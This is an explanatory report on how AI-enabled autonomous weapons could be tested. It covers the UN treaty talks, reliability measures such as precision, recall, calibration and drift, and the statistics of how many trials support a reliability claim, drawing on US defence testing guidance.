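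### Testing in the UN talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. In their December 2025 draft, the experts provisionally agreed to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. They also wrote that states "should" conduct testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations, so that people understand what the weapons can and cannot do, but they set no pass mark. Stop Killer Robots asked the experts to make these provisions legal duties and to restore wording on predictability and reliability.

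Delegates still disagreed about how predictable and reliable a weapon must be at the experts' final session, which ended on 4 September 2026. Singapore's delegate noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard the text required, according to a United Nations transcript. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had also softened a related paragraph. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that understanding is difficult to ensure, so states would instead ensure that people could understand a weapon's use and effects. A state could meet this weaker duty by producing a clear test report, even if no commander read it.

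The experts adopted their report by consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, arguing that existing law already applies in full. The ICRC agrees that existing law applies and already prohibits inherently indiscriminate autonomous weapons, but says it leaves some questions about autonomous weapons unresolved.

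On 21 November 2026, the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 in the morning (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding. The wording that Løvold quotes does not mention testing. If diplomats build on the experts' work, the instrument will probably include testing as one way for states to show that people can understand what a weapon will do.

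## Which reliability measures testers could agree on

Testers have to agree on what to measure before anyone can set a pass mark for an AI-enabled weapon. The formulas are mostly simple. It is harder to decide what counts as a failure, which conditions to test in, and whether to use the same measures for every weapon.

### Why a single accuracy figure misleads

Suppose a drone's detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. It flags 95 of those 100. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 civilian objects, which makes 99 false alarms. Testers can describe this result in at least four ways:

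recall = military objects flagged ÷ all military objects = 95 ÷ 100 = 95%

false-alarm rate = civilian objects flagged ÷ all civilian objects = 99 ÷ 9,900 = 1%

precision = military objects flagged ÷ everything flagged = 95 ÷ 194 = 49%

accuracy = correct decisions ÷ all objects = 9,896 ÷ 10,000 = 98.96%

The last formula follows the definition in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the US Department of Defense's operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A supplier could truthfully advertise this detector as 99% accurate, although more than half of the objects it flags are civilian. A detector that never flagged anything would score slightly higher, at 99.00%, because it would be right about all 9,900 civilian objects. The department's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing gives the similar example of a model that always predicts no terrorist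 attack, which would be right almost every time but useless.

Precision depends on the detector and also on how common real targets are. If p is the share of objects that are military, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this formula to the same detector in four places. The last row gives averages, so it contains fractions of an object.

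| Military objects among 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 99.0% | 97.00% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91.3% | 98.60% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49.0% | 98.96% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 8.7% | 99.00% |

As targets become rarer, a detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are right, falls sharply while its accuracy rises. If 99% of its alarms are right on a test range with equal numbers of tanks and civilian vehicles, more than nine in ten will be wrong in a town where one vehicle in 1,000 is military.

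Testers would therefore do better to publish recall and the false-alarm rate, and let commanders work out the precision they can expect in a particular area. Even these two figures vary somewhat from one area to another. A detector that rarely mistakes a bus for a tank may often mistake a tractor with a long front loader for one, which would raise its false-alarm rate in farming country.

Developers can also improve one figure by letting the other get worse. The detector gives each object a score and flags those above a threshold. A stricter threshold might cut recall to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 0.1%. The detector would then flag 80 of the 100 military objects and about ten civilian ones, for a precision of 89%. Because each supplier can pick the threshold that makes its own product look best, testers can compare two products fairly by plotting recall against the false-alarm rate at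 every threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic curve.

Some engineers combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The original detector has an F1 score of 0.65. A detector that found only 49 of the 100 military objects but raised just two or three false alarms would get the same score, though a commander would use the two for quite different jobs. The Department of Defense objects to F1 because on most real missions precision and recall do not matter equally.

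Testers also need rules for counting errors, such as whether to count them per frame or per vehicle. A camera that films one bus for 30 seconds at ten frames a second produces 300 pictures of it. If the model mislabels 1% of frames, and its errors are independent, it has a 95% chance of mislabelling that bus at least once. Real errors tend to cluster, so the chance would probably be lower, but a commander still can't infer much about the false-alarm rate per vehicle from the rate per frame.

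Testers also need to agree on how to average results across types of target. Suppose a model recognises 98% of 950 lorries and 40% of 50 rocket launchers. Pooling all the vehicles gives a recall of 95%, while averaging the two types equally gives 69%. Both methods are standard, and a supplier whose model does poorly on rocket launchers will prefer pooling.

### Breakdowns and failed missions

For motors, batteries and radios, testers can use mean time between failures (MTBF), the total operating time divided by the number of failures. If a group of drones flies for 400 hours and breaks down eight times, the MTBF is 50 hours. Assuming that a failure is equally likely in every hour, the chance of completing a flight of length t without one is

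reliability = e^(−t/MTBF)

For a 20-minute flight, this comes to 99.3%.

The assumption suits parts that fail at random but not a trained model, whose mistakes depend on its inputs. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles. Over a road with 200 civilian vehicles an hour, it will make a mistake every 30 minutes on average. Over farmland with two an hour, it will make one every 50 hours, even though its error rate per vehicle is the same. Testers could keep MTBF for hardware faults and software crashes, and count the model's mistakes per vehicle observed. They would have to report both, because Directive 3000.09 counts a misidentified target as a failure even when every part worked.

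Mission success rate, the number of successful missions divided by the number attempted, comes closest to what a commander wants to know because it covers every stage of the mission. If launch, search, recognition and strike independently succeed 95%, 90%, 95% and 90% of the time, the mission succeeds 73% of the time. But engineers can't tell from that 73% which stage to fix, and the rate changes with the mix of easy and hard missions in the test.

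A success rate also treats all failures alike. Two drones might each succeed in 80 missions out of 100. If the first comes down in an empty field in all 20 failures, while the second does so in 15 and attacks a bus in the other five, a commander would not consider them equally reliable. Testers therefore need a separate rate of wrongful attacks. They also need to define an attempt, since a unit can raise its success rate by leaving out launches it cancelled. It is a separate problem to work out how many missions they must fly to establish either rate.

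### Whether the model's confidence means anything

Many models attach a confidence to each label, such as "tank, 90%". A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are right. To measure this, testers sort the labels into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence, c, with the share that were right, a. Weighting each gap by the number of labels in the group, n, out of N in total, gives

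calibration error = (n₁/N)|a₁ − c₁| + (n₂/N)|a₂ − c₂| + …

Suppose a model gives 600 labels with an average confidence of 95% and gets 85% of them right. It gives another 400 with an average confidence of 65% and gets 65% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or six percentage points. All of that error comes from the more confident group, so the operator should be wary of those labels.

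A model can have a good calibration score without being useful. In the example with 100 military objects among 10,000, a model that gave every object a 1% chance of being military would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell the military objects from the others.

Calibration also fails when the share of targets changes. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of pictures, half of which show tanks. When it labels a picture "tank" with 99% confidence, the picture is 99 times as likely to come from a tank as from something else. In an area where only one vehicle in 100 is a tank, the odds before looking are 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 99 makes them even, so the label will be right only half the time.

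*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) suggests, as an example of a safeguard, that engineers might prove mathematically that a weapon will not fire unless it classifies the target as hostile with more than 99% confidence. The proof would be worth having, but it would guarantee only that the weapon kept to that threshold. Testers would still have to check, in the place where the weapon will be used, how often a label with 99% confidence is wrong.

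### Jamming, altered pictures and untested conditions

To measure robustness, testers can run the same trial with and without interference:

loss = score without interference − score with interference

If jamming cuts a drone's mission success rate from 80% to 60%, the loss is 20 percentage points. A rival that falls from 50% to 45% loses only five points but is still the worse drone under jamming, so testers should publish the scores with and without jamming as well as the loss. Because the result also depends on the strength of the interference, two test ranges can compare results only if they use similar jammers at similar power and distance, or plot the score against jamming power.

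Tests with deliberately altered pictures are harder to standardise, because testers have to search for the alterations that do the most harm. A search that cuts recall from 95% to 70% shows that an enemy could do at least that much damage, but a more skilful team might reduce recall further. In its manual, the Department of Defense requires live-fire testing to include attempts to deceive a model, corrupt its data and extract information from it, but does not specify how much effort testers must make.

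Developers can train a model to do better in its worst cases, but this often lowers its average score. If testers agreed to measure only the average, they would reward developers for neglecting the rare conditions that an enemy will look for.

Coverage measures how much of the operating conditions a test has sampled. For the small drone, the terrain, light, weather, vehicle types, camouflage and jamming settings in the earlier example make 24,000 combinations. Testers can instead aim to cover every pair of settings, such as netting with rain or dusk with jamming:

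pairwise coverage = pairs of settings tested ÷ all possible pairs

There are 469 such pairs, and each flight covers 15 of them. The testers would need at least 60 flights, because the six kinds of terrain and ten vehicle types alone make 60 pairs. A good plan would not need many more, so they would fly far fewer than 24,000 flights. But the plan could miss a failure that happens only when netting, dusk and rain coincide. Coverage also measures only which conditions were tested, so it could be 100% even if the drone failed every flight.

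Coverage can also compare sets of pictures. In its February guidebook, the Department of Defense warns testers against using test pictures that are too similar to the training pictures or too different from them. Pictures that are too similar show little about how the model handles new conditions, and testers learn little from pictures so different that the model fails. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure the difference, including the share of combinations in one set that are missing from the other. The department says that measures of how well the data match the conditions of actual use are generally lacking, and that testers will probably have to rely on expert judgement until they have test results.

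### Drift after fielding

The direct way to measure drift is to subtract a weapon's current score from its score when officials approved it. In the earlier example, extra netting lowered the drone's score by 17 percentage points. But calculating the new score requires ground truth, which a unit in combat rarely has.

An indirect method is to measure how far the camera's pictures have changed. One simple measure takes the share of pictures in each category, during the test and now, and halves the sum of the differences:

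input drift = ½(|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

When the share of vehicles under netting rises from 5% to 50%, as in that example, this gives ½(45% + 45%), or 45%. A computer can calculate the figure without a record of which vehicles were tanks, provided that it can recognise netting. The figure can overstate or understate the effect on the model. Snow might change every picture without affecting the model's labels, while a new paint that barely changes the figure might make the model fail completely. The Department of Defense adds that measuring drift may require extra equipment, not needed for any mission, to record the model's inputs and outputs. This is another reason for testers to join a programme early.

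Someone also has to decide how much drift is too much. The department's manual requires programme managers to set criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding, but lets them choose the criteria. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would make continuous monitoring of AI-enabled weapons a legal requirement. It uses the same undefined standard as Directive 3000.09, "sufficient confidence" that each weapon still works as intended. Senator Schiff introduced the bill in June 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

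### The operator and the machine together

When a person approves each target, the precision of the detector and operator together matters more than the detector's own precision. Suppose an alert operator reviews the earlier detector's 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and accepts 93 of the correct alarms and 20 of the false ones. Together they find 93 of the 100 military objects with a precision of 82%. At the end of a long shift, the same operator might accept the same 93 correct alarms but 59 false ones, and the precision would fall to 61% although the detector had not changed.

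Testers can score an operator and machine together with the same formulas they use for the detector, and also measure how long the pair takes to decide. They should also have operators do the task without the machine, since otherwise they cannot tell whether it helps. All these results depend on who takes part. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which coordinates its work on AI, advises testers to evaluate training with ordinary soldiers rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews.

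The CDAO lists 13 aspects of how people work with AI, including workload, trust, and whether operators know the system's limits. It considers trust well calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its performance justifies. Testers could measure this by recording how often operators accept the system's correct labels and reject its wrong ones. The CDAO found no ready-made measures for two of the aspects, the value of the system's explanations and the unexpected behaviour that arises when people and machines interact.

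The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) recommends standard measures of how well operators understand the situation, adjusted for stress, workload and fatigue. It also acknowledges that these methods assume people react in predictable and generalisable ways, which may not hold in combat. Of the measures discussed here, testers are probably furthest from agreeing on those of the operator and machine together. These may also matter most for weapons that depend on a person to catch the model's mistakes.

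### What US guidance requires

Manual 5000.101 is the most authoritative American document on these measures, because the services must follow its procedures in operational and live-fire testing. Each programme's test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how the programme will derive others to suit its mission. Testers must withhold from the developers a set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and includes new and unusual conditions.

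The manual leaves each programme to set its own performance requirements, so two programmes could follow it fully and approve detectors with very different false-alarm rates. Its measures do not include calibration of a model's stated confidence. It does require testers to assess whether a system follows five ethical principles, including that AI should be "equitable". CNAS wants officials to turn such principles into quantities that testers can measure. For a vehicle detector, that might mean comparing false-alarm rates for the vehicles that different communities drive.

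The manual's biggest gap is that it excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature. The Department of Defense wrote it mainly for supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. It therefore covers the model that labels vehicles, but not an interceptor that learned to fly by trial and error or a language model that helps plan attacks. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the manual with its original date and no amendments in July 2026. Since the manual is department policy and not law, the new Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive it for a particular weapon.

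The two 2025 guidebooks are advisory. The February guidebook covers measures for trained models more fully, with formulas and warnings about their misuse, but its section on assessing models sets no pass marks. As of June 2026, the *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, showed no replacement for it. The September guidebook covers whole autonomous systems, including how to test them with their operators, and says it is "not a directive". The office responsible for both guidebooks was still working on binding policy in May 2026 and told testers, on the Department of Defense web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, to use its guidance in the meantime.

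The CDAO has written its own frameworks, which define reliability in the conventional way and cover testing of the model, its integration into a larger system, its use by people, and its performance on realistic missions. The CDAO recommends that testers set post-fielding performance thresholds for intervention, but the Department of Defense's summary of the frameworks gives no figures for them. The frameworks are also advice, and their current standing is less clear than the manual's because they appear neither on the official list of manuals nor in the university's log.

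The CDAO also offers shared test tools, called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability. Browne and Bailey describe the Pentagon's test infrastructure programmes as an effort to provide common test data and measures. Shared software could settle many small disputes over counting, since two testers who run the same program on the same pictures will handle frames, vehicles and averages the same way. People would still have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, and the software can't make the pictures resemble the next battlefield.

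American testers therefore have a common vocabulary and a long list of topics, but none of these documents sets a common standard for passing a weapon. The standard test methods that President Trump ordered in June 2026 might set one, though test methods don't have to include pass marks.

### Whether every weapon should face the same measures

Supporters of common measures want buyers to be able to compare products. The detector in the first example shows how easily suppliers can prevent this. One supplier could advertise 99% accuracy, another 95% recall, and a third 99% precision on a test set that was half tanks. All three could be selling the same detector, with a precision of 49% where the buyer means to use it. Browne and Bailey quote a national commission on AI, which found that agencies "lack common metrics" for judging whether AI systems will perform as intended.

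Browne, an Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, propose a common framework modelled on technology readiness levels, the scale from one to nine that the Pentagon uses to describe how mature a technology is. They object that an AI model can reach level seven, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on anything unlike its training data. Under their framework, an AI-enabled system would have to pass five gates:

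- alignment, meaning that it does what commanders intend and stays within their limits
- justified confidence, from test results over many conditions
- governance, including version control and monitoring
- data readiness, meaning enough suitable data for training and testing
- human readiness, meaning trained operators and clear procedures

Independent assessors would judge each system, partly to counter developers' optimism. For a targeting model, testers might test it on a standard set of images and require a certain accuracy with little uncertainty.

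The framework would make it harder for a programme to ignore a weakness, since officials would have to record any gate that a system had not fully passed. But Browne and Bailey set no pass marks either, and they do not score a real weapon, so they have not shown that different assessors would reach the same verdict. They concede that deciding what counts as aligned enough is partly a value judgement, and that governance can become a box-ticking exercise. Their proposed accuracy test would also repeat the problem in the first example unless the standard images contained a realistic share of targets. Testers could more easily use the gates as report headings than as scores.

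Critics of fixed measures reply that a measure must depend on the mission. A reconnaissance drone with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate may be excellent, because an analyst can look through the 194 flagged pictures and discard the 99 civilian ones. The same figures would be intolerable for a drone that attacks whatever it flags. Recall may have no clear meaning for an agent that drafts battle plans, since several plans could be good and nobody can list them all in advance.

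Officials may also choose the wrong measure early and then be stuck with it. The Department of Defense warns in its February guidebook that the wrong measure can do more harm than none, and that fixing evaluation criteria too soon can hinder development because developers and testers learn what matters as they go. In Shield AI's early flights, for example, human pilots noticed a closing-speed problem that the company's targets for winning dogfights did not capture.

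CNAS (2024) called for "clear performance indicators and evaluation metrics", and its 2025 study recommends that programme offices keep revising the main measures with testers and operators, because a model's technical scores may not correspond to its performance in operations. Another reason to revise the measures is that enemies "will try to counter our systems", as Jack Shanahan, the former Pentagon AI chief, said at the study's launch (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

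A supplier can also get an inflated score on a fixed test without cheating. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model, each of which would recognise 90% of vehicles in the long run, and submits them all to a standard test of 1,000 pictures. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average nearly 92% through luck alone. The supplier can advertise that version in good faith, although it is no better than the other 19. Keeping the test pictures secret doesn't prevent this, because the supplier only needs the scores. Testers can limit the number of submissions, or score the winning version again on fresh pictures before anyone relies on the result.

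Testers could settle much of the dispute by separating the measures from the pass marks. They could agree to report recall, false alarms per vehicle, wrongful attacks and mission success in the same way for every weapon that searches for targets, and to list the software version, threshold and operating conditions with each figure. Buyers could then set their own limits, such as one false alarm in 100 for reconnaissance and one in 10,000 for an attack drone. Testers at the counter-drone exercise at Yuma in September 2026 used common standards and stored their results together, which suggests that common reporting is achievable, at least within one class of equipment.

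Common measures for robustness and for operators will take longer, since testers would first have to agree on jammer settings, types of camouflage and how to choose the crews. They will also want to change these tests as the enemy adapts. Each time, they can run the same version of a weapon through both the old test and the new one. Suppose it scores 94% on the old test and 88% on the new one. If next month's update scores 90% on the new test, buyers will know that the weapon has improved from 88%, not declined from 94%.

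## How many trials a reliability claim needs

A drone that fails one mission in ten on average will still complete ten in a row about a third of the time, so a perfect record over ten missions is not enough to distinguish it from a much better drone. Once testers have agreed what counts as a failure, they can calculate how many missions without one they need to support a reliability claim. For AI-enabled weapons, they may need many more trials than the usual formula suggests, and may have to start again after an update.

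### The zero-failure rule

Let R be a weapon's reliability, and suppose that its trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. The chance that n trials all succeed is then R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Testers also choose a confidence level, C, which is how often their method would give a correct bound if they repeated the whole test many times. (It is unrelated to the confidence that a model attaches to its labels.) To show reliability R at confidence C, they need enough trials that any weapon worse than R would have less than a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

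Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because R is less than 1, ln(R) is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

For 90% reliability at 90% confidence, this comes to 21.9, so testers need 22 successes and no failures.

| Reliability claimed | Confidence level | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |
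| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |

Jose (2023) describes this formula, which engineers call the success run theorem, as one of the most common ways to justify a sample size. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability instead of 99% takes ten times as many trials, because failures are ten times rarer. Raising the confidence level adds fewer trials. Demonstrating 99% reliability takes 299 trials at 95% confidence and 459 at 99% confidence.

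Some conventional requirements are low enough to make such tests practical. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning* gives the example of a howitzer that must have a 75% chance of completing an 18-hour mission without a failure. Eleven missions without a failure would demonstrate this at 95% confidence. If a buyer will accept only one false alarm per 10,000 civilian vehicles from an attack drone, testers would have to show the drone 29,956 civilian vehicles without a false alarm to reach the same confidence.

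For hardware that runs continuously, testers can count hours instead of missions and measure reliability as mean time between failures (MTBF). If the failure rate is constant, the chance of running for time T without a failure is e^(−T/MTBF), and setting this equal to 5% gives T ≈ 3 × MTBF. To claim an MTBF of at least 50 hours with 95% confidence, testers must fly for about 150 hours without a failure, or 450 flights of 20 minutes. They can divide these hours among several drones only if the failure rate stays constant as the drones age, because ten new drones flying 15 hours each would not reveal a motor that wears out after 40 hours.

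### Why good weapons fail short tests

A zero-failure test protects the buyer from unreliable weapons but also rejects many reliable ones. A drone with a true reliability of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 missions without a failure.

Kensler's *Reliability Test Planning for Mean Time Between Failures* (2014) makes the same objection to a different "three times rule", a popular one under which testers run a system for three times the required MTBF, allow one failure and claim 80% confidence. In its example, an unmanned aircraft needs an MTBF above 100 hours and actually has one of 200, but it would still fail the 300-hour test 44% of the time. The aircraft would pass a 908-hour test that allowed six failures 83% of the time, at the same confidence level.

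To claim 99% reliability at 95% confidence, testers can allow one failure in 473 trials or two in 628, but they must choose the plan beforehand. If they require 299 straight successful missions and restart the count after each failure, an unchanged drone with 99% reliability has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. DOT&E sets no default levels for the risks of accepting a bad weapon or rejecting a good one, and asks each programme to justify the levels it chooses.

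A supplier could also pass the test by making its weapon too cautious. In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) studied software that estimates customers' ages for shops selling restricted goods. They set the threshold so that the software caught every minor in the test, then counted how many adults it would also stop. In one simulated test with 600 minors, it stopped 29% of the adults. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold after seeing the results can make the software look more reliable than it is, so testers need to fix a drone's threshold before the first flight. They also need to require a minimum recall, because a drone that attacks nothing would otherwise pass.

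### Three hundred flights that count as 77

Repeated flights in the same scene break the assumption of independence. Because a frozen model tends to repeat its answers, 30 flights past one tank in the same light may be closer to one trial than to 30. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 when results from the same scene are no more alike than results from different scenes, and 1 when every flight in a scene gives the same result. If testers fly m times in each scene, then n flights count as roughly

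effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If testers make 300 flights, 30 in each of ten scenes, and the correlation between results in the same scene is 0.1, those flights count as 300 ÷ 3.9, or about 77 independent trials. With no failures, they support a reliability of about 96% at 95% confidence, rather than the 99% that 300 independent trials would support. By this formula, no number of extra flights in the same ten scenes would count as more than 100 trials, but 300 flights spread evenly over 100 scenes would count as 250.

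Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that this correction is a first-order heuristic. With the same record of no failures and the same correlation, a fuller model that gives each scene its own failure rate supports a reliability of nearly 98%, which is higher than 96% but still short of the claim.

Testers also have to estimate the correlation. They can fly each scene several times and compare the variation between scenes with the variation within them, which is how *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates hard tasks from inconsistent behaviour by AI agents. But if every flight succeeds, there is no variation to compare, so testers would need earlier trials that included failures, or a finer measure such as how far the model's score for "tank" exceeded its score for "lorry".

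For some kinds of AI, a correlation of 0.1 is far too low. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models judged the same items ten times each. The correlation between repeated judgments was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments counted as fewer than two independent ones. These figures do not apply to a vehicle detector, but they are a good reason not to test a planning agent by giving it the same problem repeatedly. Agents that work together are even harder to measure. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

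A perfect test record can be less reassuring than one with a few failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found this in some scenarios when they analysed safety claims about nuclear plants and self-driving vehicles. A plausible reason is that a few scattered failures suggest the test results are not strongly correlated, whereas a perfect record could come from a system that has not yet entered the conditions in which it fails repeatedly.

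### Flights in the wrong conditions

A record without failures supports a reliability claim only for the mix of conditions that testers sampled. If a drone completes 299 missions over desert without a failure, but a fifth of its real missions will be over snow, its overall reliability could be as low as 79%. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), in advice to the Pentagon on testing AI models, distinguished between the size of a test set and its diversity. A larger set reduces random error, but testers need a more diverse one to reduce bias.

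*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example in which two testers report 94% and 86% accuracy for the same model because they tested it on different mixes of pictures. Weighting either tester's results by the mix in real use gives 90.7%.

### When an update voids the evidence

Strictly, a failure-free record applies only to the software version that flew. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes this a condition for statistical claims about self-driving vehicles. It adds that each new version needs some road testing, even if earlier versions improved steadily.

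If a developer updates a drone every 30 days, testers must run about ten trials a day to complete 299 on each version. They would finish just as the next version arrived, so units would have to fly either an unproven version or an old one. A claim of 99.9% reliability would require about 100 trials a day.

Testers can skip most retesting when an update changes only one part of the weapon. After a change to the radio software, for example, they might repeat only the radio tests and a few complete missions. This assumes that engineers know everything the change could affect, which is reasonable for well-separated parts but not for a retrained model.

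For a retrained model, regression tests on stored recordings can help testers choose the first live flights. If the retrained model changes 60 of 10,000 labels, and 15 of those changes are new mistakes, mostly on buses at dusk, testers should start by flying the drone past buses at dusk. The method works only if the recordings include the conditions in which the new version is worse. This testing suits American rules for military software, which emphasise reusable test scripts and automated data collection, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026). The core rules are less specific about the statistical performance required of an AI system, and leave that to supplementary guidance.

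An agent's answers can vary even when nothing has changed, so Richard and colleagues conclude that testers should compare the spread of results across many runs instead of checking whether two outputs match.

### Counting earlier tests at a discount

Bayesian methods let testers combine new trials with older evidence. Testers start with a prior, a distribution that describes which reliabilities are plausible before the new test, and update it with each result. For pass-or-fail trials, they often use a beta distribution, which has one parameter for successes and another for failures. Each success adds one to the first parameter, and each failure adds one to the second. Testers can give old trials less weight by starting with smaller parameters.

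*A Bayesian Approach to Army Reliability Evaluations* (Griffiths and Thompson, 2014) describes how the Army Evaluation Command did this for a missile with a new payload. The previous version had succeeded in 116 of 124 trials, or 93.5%. Counting those trials at full weight would have given parameters of 117 and 9. Because nobody had yet tested the new payload, the evaluators used 16 and 2.03 instead. This kept 93.5% as the most likely value but gave the old record only about as much weight as 16 trials.

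The new missile then succeeded in six of seven shots, all of the next 16 and all of the last 15, which raised the parameters to 53 and 3.03. With that record as the prior, the missile could fail once in a final 20-round test and still pass. A conventional 20-round test would have allowed no failures.

In *Bayesian Hierarchical Models for Common Components Across Multiple System Configurations*, Fronczyk, Dickinson and colleagues (2015) calculated a larger reduction in testing for the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, which replaces the Humvee. They used data from three earlier test phases to plan a test of the vehicle's fire-extinguishing system. With one failure allowed and a nominal 10% risk of accepting a bad system, the Bayesian plan required 2,940 miles and the classical plan 7,780. The risk of rejecting a good system was 5% under the Bayesian plan and 58% under the classical one. This was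 a proof of concept for one kind of failure, and the team had not yet planned a test for the whole vehicle.

Ignoring earlier data can also mislead. *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, by Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, describes an operational test of the Stryker armoured vehicle in which one version appeared to average 8,494 miles between failures that ended a mission. That figure was based on a single failure, and none of the six vehicles had driven more than 2,000 miles. Earlier developmental testing had put the average below 2,200 miles.

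For AI, the hard part is deciding how much to discount trials of an earlier model. At the Army's rate, 299 failure-free flights with last month's model would count as about 39, so testers would still need about 260 with the new one. Even that rate may give the old flights too much weight, because a new payload leaves most of a missile unchanged, whereas retraining changes the part that recognises the targets.

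Adding old and new results together can hide a new version's failures. If an old version flew 1,000 missions without a failure and the new one fails two of its first 50, the pooled success rate is 99.8%, although the new version has failed 4% of the time. DOT&E tells testers not to pool data this way, and its *Bayesian Methods* also rules out priors so strong that new results can hardly change them.

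### Getting more from each trial

In sequential testing, testers review the record after every flight and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose they want to pass a drone that fails 0.2% of its missions and reject one that fails 1%. They accept about a 5% chance of passing the bad drone and up to a 10% chance of rejecting the good one. If they fixed the number of flights in advance, they would need 773 and would pass a drone that failed no more than three times.

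In the sequential version, each success multiplies the odds that the drone is the bad one by 0.99 ÷ 0.998, and each failure multiplies them by 0.01 ÷ 0.002, or five. Testers could pass the drone after 360 clean flights, but each failure would add about 200 more. They would reject it if a second failure occurred within the first 122 flights. On average, they would need about 530 flights to decide on the good drone and 310 to decide on the bad one. They would have to mix the conditions from the start, or they might stop before reaching the hard ones. No sequential plan can show 99% reliability at 95% confidence with fewer than 299 clean flights.

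A designed experiment changes several conditions at once according to a plan. Netting, dusk, snow and jamming, each either present or absent, make 16 combinations. If testers fly each combination once, they get eight flights with each condition and eight without it, so every flight helps measure all four effects. Changing one condition at a time would take 40 flights to give groups of the same size. In an older study, the National Academies found no evidence that the American operational tests they examined were planned methodically.

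Designed experiments assume that conditions affect performance separately or in simple combinations, which may not be true for a trained model. Sixteen flights without a failure support a reliability of only 83%, even if the flights are independent and match the real mix of conditions. An experiment of this size is more useful for finding the conditions in which a drone performs poorly than for proving that it rarely fails.

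Testers can also search for failures. Kaur argues that a search is more valuable the more its results differ between good and bad systems. Suppose a red team can find a serious fault in 90% of bad drones and 10% of good ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the drone is bad fall by a factor of nine. If bad drones failed in 0.1% of random trials and good ones in 0.05%, testers would need about 4,400 trials without a failure to lower the odds as much. But if the red team could find a serious fault in 85% of good drones instead of 10%, finding nothing would lower the odds by only a third.

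Those success rates are illustrative, and testers would have to estimate real ones, perhaps by hiding known faults in drones and counting how many the red team found. A commander also cannot use the search to estimate how often the drone will fail in service, because the red team picks conditions likely to cause failures.

Browne and Bailey expect an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties. Suppose a drone completes 3,000 simulated missions, and testers repeat 30 of them live with the same result. By the zero-failure rule, 30 matches show only that the simulator is right at least 90% of the time. Those 30 live successes would have supported a claim of 90% reliability on their own. To claim higher reliability, testers have to assume that the simulator's errors are small. They can check this better if they compare simulated and live measurements, such as the distance at which the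 drone first recognised a tank, rather than just passes and failures.

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) suggests a way to collect live trials without booking a range. A force would first field a system's least risky function under supervision, while the system recorded what it would have done with riskier ones. The vehicle-recognising drone could fly with an operator choosing the targets and log the vehicles it would have attacked. Testers would still need ground truth for those vehicles, and the log would not show where the drone would have flown next if it had been operating autonomously.

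### What 299 trials cost

Two examples with invented prices illustrate when test ranges limit the number of trials. Suppose a range charges 100,000 dollars a day and runs 40 small-drone flights in that time, so each flight costs 2,500 dollars. Suppose also that a trial of a large autonomous aircraft, with crewed jets and realistic targets, costs 250,000 dollars, and that the range can run four a day.

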